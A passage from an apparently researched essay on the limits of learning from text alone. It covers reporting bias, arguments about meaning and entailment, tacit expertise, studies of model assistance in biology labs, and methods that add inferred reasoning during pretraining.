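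The larger models also agreed more closely with people's judgements, while their agreement with the counts from books levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that large models can overcome at least this basic kind of reporting bias. They acknowledge that longer passages may state the colours outright, and large models may remember more of these statements. The models may also have learned that people use "most bananas" when they mean the usual colour. In either case, the text contained the answer, though the simplest way of counting missed it.

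Greater size and more data did not have the same effect on models that learn from pictures and captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that someone is more likely to caption a photo "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge web collection, describe where things are in relation to one another. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and the order of events, open models scored 54 points below people on average. Extrapolating from their results, they found that one family of models would need to be impractically large or train on an impractical amount of data to match people.

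Kamath and colleagues suggest that colours are easier because black looks much the same on shoes as on a horse, while "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". The models in their scaling tests also learned only from captions, which probably contain less indirect evidence of such facts than books do. Asking people specifically for what they usually leave out produced captions with more counting, spatial detail, negation and information about time, and training on these captions improved the models.

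### Can text teach what words refer to?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that text leaves out meaning itself. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation.

In one thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can make convincing small talk, and it can answer detailed plans for a coconut catapult with "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected words such as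 "stick" with the objects they refer to.

Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 with a similar question, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" But GPT-2 was a weak model, and the web contains far more advice about bears than two islanders' telegrams would.

Merrill and colleagues reply that what people write depends on what their sentences mean, so the text contains information about meaning. They study entailment: sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For instance, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat". In the simplest case, they assume that each writer picks sentences at random from all those the writer believes. Let p(x, y) be the probability that a text begins with x and continues with y. They prove that x entails y exactly when

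p(x, y) = p(x, x).

Suppose each writer believes ten sentences and chooses at random among them each time he writes one. Anyone who believes "John has at least two cats" also believes "John has a cat." After writing "John has at least two cats," he therefore writes "John has a cat" next with a probability of 1/10, the same as the probability that he repeats himself. Now suppose that half of those who write "John has a cat" think he has only one. After that sentence, the probability of a repetition is still 1/10, but the probability of "John has at least two cats" is only 1/20. The difference shows that having a cat does not entail having two.

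Real people don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore prove a second result for writers who try to be informative and brief and never repeat information for its own sake. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, end) = p(y, y) / p(y, end),

where "end" means that the text stops there. In other words, y is as redundant after x as it is after y itself.

Both results apply to a perfect predictor. Estimating the probabilities by counting would require about 10 billion sentences of training text for four-word sentences, roughly as much as GPT-3 had, and ten million times more for ten-word sentences. A network can generalize from similar sentences instead of counting. However, the second equation depends on how often people write the same sentence twice in a row, which is so rare that predicting it accurately hardly lowers a model's loss.

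Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including Llama 2. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the models' probabilities distinguished entailment from its absence well above chance, and models with a lower loss generally did better. But the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability of following, while the theory predicts a lower one. This seems to be because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples of books, news and other web text, between 0.24% and 1.9% of sentences already followed from the five sentences before them, whereas the theory predicts fewer than one in 10,000.

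The evidence therefore suggests that models learn something about entailment from text, though in a different way from the one the theorem describes. This doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller, because a model could learn which sentences follow from which and still be unable to pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. But proofs, legal arguments and most exam questions depend on how statements bear on one another, so a model could do better at them than most people without solving the octopus's problem.

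### Skills that practitioners can't put into words

People may also leave something unwritten because it is tacit knowledge, which they can't fully express. According to Cisco's *Tacit Knowledge*, the philosopher Michael Polanyi held that language always conveys less than a person knows. A surgeon can explain how tightly to pull a stitch, for example, but few readers could then do it properly.

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent more than three decades among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, according to Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*. He uses "interactional expertise" to mean the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) argues that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but that an individual can learn the language without having the same kind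 of body. By the same reasoning, someone who has never held a scalpel might learn to discuss surgery like a surgeon. This suggests that a model could learn a good deal about practical skills from language, though not how to perform them.

But Collins learned by talking to physicists, while a model learns mostly from what they write. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) argues that this difference matters. In an earlier study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they recognized it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper struck them as typical anti-relativity work. Collins and Thorne attribute such judgements largely to tacit knowledge that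 experts acquire by talking to one another in closed groups, which models don't currently have access to.

A model could learn some of the physicists' reasons from the published record, such as that an author has accomplished little or that a journal's articles mostly cite one another. Collins and Thorne object that nobody could say exactly how much self-citation is too much, but a network can learn such distinctions from examples without a stated rule. Their argument is stronger for new research that experts have discussed but not yet assessed in writing.

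### Written tests and laboratory work

Two kinds of measurement in biology show how far written knowledge can be from practical success. In 2025, Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Leading models outscore experts on written biology tests of this kind. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on a related test about work with human pathogens, compared with 31% for experts. But models don't outscore experts on every written test. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates.

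*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners do laboratory work themselves. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

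These results are compatible with the models' high test scores because the trial and the tests measured different things. A written test measures whether a model can answer a precise question from an expert. In the trial, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the model's answer and carry out the advice by hand. The comparison groups also differed. The tests compared models with experts, while the trial compared beginners who had a model and the internet with beginners who had only the internet. A model could therefore outscore experts on the tests and still add little to what a beginner can find online.

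The trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps in the procedures.

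Tacit knowledge may account for some of the failures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey practical skills better than text. But on one task the models often made mistakes in the written planning, which doesn't depend on manual skill. Another task, keeping cells alive, was expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of those with only the internet managed it, as did 68.8% of those with models. The trial therefore shows that good answers on paper don't guarantee success in the laboratory, but not how much of that gap comes from knowledge that nobody can write down. It also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help beginners more.

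### What nobody has observed or published

Some facts are missing from text because nobody knows them. Until someone tests a new compound, people will write the same things about it whether or not it cures a disease. A model can only extrapolate from similar compounds. This may work well for ordinary compounds, but breakthrough compounds often behave differently from the ones they resemble.

In other cases somebody knows the answer but hasn't published it. A company that abandons a drug after a failed trial may leave only a hint, such as silence after its early announcements. If the company would have gone just as quiet after running out of money, that silence is weak evidence about the drug. Such private knowledge can be valuable. In the study of AI research, models ranked new ideas better after researchers gave them the lessons of earlier experiments. Better reasoning would help a model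 decide which experiment to run, but it could not supply the missing result.

### Images, video and recorded work

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. He has pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models get from text. He thinks AI systems need to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

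But the amount of data is a poor guide to what a model can learn from it. A single labelled photograph could teach a model which side is left, something no amount of text can do, while years of video of a child's bedroom would contain no proofs of theorems. LeCun's argument is most convincing for physical skills and for facts about space and movement that people rarely describe, and less so for mathematics or law, where people write down much more of what matters.

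Many models now learn from images as well as text, so they may not share this limit of text. But images don't automatically supply what text leaves out, as Kamath and colleagues found with captions. Models may also rely on prior knowledge instead of what a picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, could count things in altered pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged chicken. The models failed, apparently because prior knowledge, such as that chickens have two legs, swayed their answers. Collins and Thorne describe a similar problem with text, where a familiar puzzle can dominate the training data so much that models miss a small change that makes the usual answer nonsensical.

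Developers could also collect recordings of experts at work. Recorded meetings would give models some of the spoken discussion that Collins and Thorne consider essential, if the experts agreed to share it. Video of operations or laboratory work would show movements that practitioners find hard to describe. Sensors in surgical instruments could measure forces that video would not show, such as how hard a surgeon pulls on a thread.

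## Reasoning that leaves no written record

People also leave out most of the thinking behind what they do write. A published proof omits failed attempts, and a company announcing a decision rarely describes the arguments that led to it. As a result, a model's training text contains the results of reasoning far more often than the reasoning itself.

*Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, argued that this would hold language models back. GPT-4 had probably read the Sherlock Holmes stories, the author wrote, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised their plots. It had seen working programs but not the debugging. Teachers don't expect children to learn multiplication from a list of correct products, so they show them a method and have them practise it. GPT-4 tried ten times to multiply 3,523 by 5,573 and never got the right answer, 19,633,679.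 (The author acknowledged that the way tokens split up long numbers makes such sums especially hard for language models.)

### When the writer skips the steps

Suppose a web page reads, "The school bought 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gave 13 pencils to each of its 29 pupils, which left 31." The writer had to work out three things:

17 × 24 = 408

13 × 29 = 377

408 − 377 = 31.

The loss rewards a model for giving "31" a high probability, but the page doesn't show the working. The model also has to do all three calculations in a single pass through its layers, because it must predict "31" as soon as it has read "left". If the writer had included the working, the model would have predicted 408, 377 and 31 in turn, with at least one new pass for each, and the last prediction would have needed only a subtraction.

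As in the factoring example, a model that can't do the arithmetic can still lower its loss with a shortcut. Since 7 × 4 ends in 8 and 3 × 9 ends in 7, the answer must end in 1. A model that tracks only last digits can therefore narrow the numbers below 100 to ten candidates. This halves its loss from 6.6 to 3.3 bits, but the model still can't work out how many pencils the school has.

Other pages, such as those in textbooks and on homework forums, do include the reasoning behind an answer, and base models learn from them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that supplying the first few tokens of an answer, without changing the model's weights, recovers most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds. This fixed opening had about the same effect as 100 steps of reinforcement learning for one open model, Olmo, and 50 steps for another, Qwen. After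 the opening, the base and trained models mostly predicted the same next tokens, so the base models must already have learned a good deal about how to continue a reasoned answer. They may have learned some of this from text written by AI systems rather than people, since recent training data can include such reasoning.

The forecasts in *Process vs. Product* have a mixed record. The post predicted that language models would be a side track on the way to human-level intelligence, and that developers would have to train models on the process of building and refining solutions. Developers have since done much of this through reinforcement learning, and reasoning scores have risen sharply. The post also expressed doubt that models would learn to work through a complex problem in words, step by step, as current reasoning models do. But it listed this possibility as one of three ways the forecast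 could fail, and suggested that adding relevant examples to the training might help.

The post's author thought each important skill might need its own training. This now looks too pessimistic, because reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved Qwen2.5-7B's programming, though a low sampling temperature achieved most of the same gain. But the author's question about how anyone would score a million machine-written novels is still relevant. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortage of questions with checkable answers as a limit on reinforcement learning.

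### Treating thoughts as hidden variables

Ordinary text is plentiful, which is one reason to try to recover the missing reasoning from it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They propose that models try to reconstruct that process during training, as a person reading a research paper tries to work out how its author reached each claim.

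Let x be a passage of text and z a thought that could have led to it. The probability of the passage depends on all the thoughts that might have come before it:

log p(x) = log Σ p(z) p(x | z),

where the sum runs over every possible z. Here p(z) is the probability of the thought before anyone has seen the passage, and p(x | z) is the probability of the passage after that thought. Nobody can add up every possible thought, so researchers use a lower bound. If q(z | x) is any method of proposing thoughts for a known passage, then

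log p(x) ≥ Σ q(z | x) log [p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)].

The two sides are equal if q assigns each thought the probability that it was the thought behind the passage. Training that raises the right-hand side raises a lower bound on log p(x).

In the pencil example, suppose that a model does the working properly 20% of the time and then writes "31" with probability 0.9. The rest of the time it guesses, and writes "31" with probability 0.01. The total probability of "31" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, a loss of 2.4 bits. If q proposes thoughts without using the answer, most of them are guesses, and the bound shows only that the loss is at most 5.3 bits. If q uses the answer and always proposes the proper working, the bound is 2.5 bits, close to the true loss.

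In practice, the model reads a passage, proposes several thoughts and gives each one the weight

w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x).

It then picks one thought at random, favoring higher weights, and trains on the passage preceded by that thought. A thought gets a high weight if it makes the passage more probable and was plausible before the model saw the passage. "The answer is 31" makes "31" nearly certain, but it's an unlikely first thought for someone who hasn't done the sum, so p(z) is low. Dividing by q reduces the weight of thoughts that the model proposes too readily once it has seen the passage.

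### Experiments with inferred thoughts

An early version of the idea, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), had the open model Mistral 7B write a short thought after every token of web pages about mathematics and other technical subjects, without seeing what came next. Training favoured thoughts that made the next few tokens more probable than the other thoughts at the same point did. Without any practice on the test questions, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Training on more general web text produced smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%.

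The thoughts hardly improved the model's predictions on average. They helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem that applies or the start of the next step in a proof. This would be expected if hard reasoning affects only a small part of the loss. The method also required a lot of computation, because the model had to generate many tokens for each one it read. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) tries to avoid this extra computation by training the model in stages until it can predict the next token without writing thoughts.

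Ruan and colleagues used the hidden-variable approach more directly. They continued training TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write down the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind each passage. Each version of TinyLlama in the comparison trained on up to 8 billion tokens in total, including repeats. The table gives the versions' scores as percentages. MMLU-STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU.

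| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 | 27.3 |
| 8 billion tokens of new text | 11.2 | 13.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, with reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 | 34.5 |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 | 35.9 |

The thoughts helped more than 8 billion tokens of new human text did. But GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the thoughts, is much better at mathematics than TinyLlama and passed on some of that ability. Paraphrases written by the same model show how much this matters, since they account for about 14 of the 20 points gained on MATH. The other 6 seem to come from keeping the thoughts separate from the text and matching each one to the passage it explains. Mixing thoughts with unrelated passages lowered the MATH score to 22.4% and the GSM8K score to 20.2%.

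To depend less on a stronger model, the researchers then used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for only 240 million tokens. After that, TinyLlama wrote its own thoughts for another 1.92 billion tokens, proposing four for each passage and choosing by weight. The researchers retrained the original TinyLlama on these thoughts, had the new version write better ones, and repeated the process. MATH scores rose for at least three rounds, although nobody gave the model an answer key. This is better evidence that ordinary text can teach a model to reason, since the only standard for a thought was how well it explained the text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) also adds generated thoughts to existing text, using up to 100 billion training tokens, and reports gains for models of different sizes.

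Dong and colleagues used a simpler reward. The model writes out its reasoning, then predicts the next token. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 otherwise. They trained one with 14 billion weights on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. Before training, the model's predictions were far worse when it reasoned first. On the easiest of three sets of test tokens, its accuracy was 41.6% without reasoning and 3.3% with it. After training, its accuracy with reasoning rose to 45.1%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

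On another set of 200 questions, the same training raised the score from 51.2% to 56.3%, while ordinary next-token prediction on the same solutions lowered it to 10.7%. Ordinary prediction thus seems to have damaged the model's habit of working through a problem before answering. But the model had learned that habit by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model would benefit from the method. Dong and colleagues also didn't compare their method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the answers to the same problems, which might have worked just as well.

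Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, did start from a base model. They rewarded each thought by how much it helped:

reward = log p(next token | context, thought) − log p(next token | context).

If the logarithms are base 2, the reward is the number of bits the thought saves. A slightly older version of the model provides the second term. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science tests before this training, 30.9% after ordinary training on the same tokens, and 36.0% after training with the reward. Nearly all of the advantage over ordinary training came from the science tests; the advantage in mathematics was one point. After all three versions received the same post-training, the lead over ordinary training shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains "compound" with post-training.

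A 12-billion-weight model improved much more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. Part of that rise may have come from learning how to answer test questions, because post-training alone raised the larger model's science average from 34.5% to 58.9%. Post-training brought it to 64.5% when the reward training came first.

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain among the 2026 successors. The team had gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, insert thoughts into web text, and trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the result. Llama then wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and another model judged whether each continuation matched the real one well enough. After a final round of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, Llama averaged 38% on five reasoning tests, compared with 12% for a base model that went straight to the final round. Because gpt-oss-120b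 had already learned to reason in its own post-training, this gain includes whatever Llama learned by copying it.

*LoopRPT* (2026) applies a similar reward to networks that run the same layers several times before predicting each token, which gives them more computation without any written thoughts. Such a network could in principle use the extra passes for the two multiplications in the pencil example. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, calls the use of rewards during pretraining a "nascent thread" of research.

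### An explanation need not be the writer's

In all these methods, a thought succeeds if it helps to predict the text, and the most helpful thought may be one that never occurred to the writer. Suppose a manager closes a factory because of a feud with its director, then announces that costs were too high. A thought about costs predicts the announcement better than a thought about the feud. In a real example, Dong and colleagues' model had to predict the word after "go over some" in a lesson on vectors. The reasoning it generated listed common ways to continue the phrase, such as "examples" and "steps", and mentioned that the page used headings. The person who wrote the lesson was presumably thinking about how to teach vectors.

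The thought does not have to be correct either. If a pupil forgets to carry the 2 in 17 × 24, he gets 388 instead of 408 and writes that 11 pencils are left. A thought with the same mistake leads the model to predict "11" and is rewarded, while a thought with the correct sum leads it to predict "31" and gets no reward. Mistakes that differ from writer to writer should still cancel out over many pages, but when most writers make the same mistake, the method rewards the reasoning that leads to it.

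Tan and colleagues address this problem in a separate experiment. A strong model judges possible continuations of a text and can also rewrite the original, so that the model being trained doesn't learn to match false or badly written passages. Their method improved factuality by 36.2% relative to standard pretraining. But training then relies on the strong model's judgments rather than on what people wrote, so mistakes that the strong model also makes can still get through.

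Inferred thoughts also tend to leave out failed attempts. The thoughts GPT-4o-mini inferred for Ruan and colleagues were clean, consistent explanations. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) tries to make such thoughts look more natural. It prompts a model to play a person who sometimes confidently misremembers a fact and then corrects the mistake. These examples may teach a model to check itself, but the mistakes are staged, so they provide little evidence about where people go wrong.

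A false account of how someone found a proof can improve a model as much as the true one if its steps are valid. Whether the account is true matters more when nobody can check the steps, as with a physician's reasons for suspecting a rare disease. A plausible explanation of the written diagnosis might leave out the observation that led to it.

### Recorded work and checked attempts

Developers can record people as they work instead of guessing how they reasoned. *Process vs. Product* describes a Google model trained on the sequence of edits that programmers made, not just on their finished code. When the researchers gave it a blank file and had it predict one edit after another, it first built a simple working skeleton and then added features, much as a programmer would.

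If a programmer stopped to think for five minutes, the recordings still showed the model only the next edit. They also didn't show programmers taking notes, looking things up or running the program. Developers could ask people to explain their thinking, but Zelikman and colleagues point out that this is expensive and gives no clear way to solve problems too hard for the people writing the explanations. Combining the records of many experts might cancel some of their errors, as it did with the chess players, but each field would need its own recordings.

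Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks avoids both problems. In the pencil example, a checking program would accept 31 and reject 11, whatever the pupil wrote. The model's own attempts include dead ends, and it can learn from those attempts even if no person has solved the problem. But *Process vs. Product* notes that the model often gets a score only at the end of a task, whereas text provides a signal at every word. The program may also accept a right answer that the model reached by faulty reasoning.

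Training on records that omit the reasoning can still prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, which record the moves but not the players' calculations. They then trained the models to imitate artificial examples of chess reasoning, and finally applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. A model's loss on the human games predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models trained on more games improved faster.
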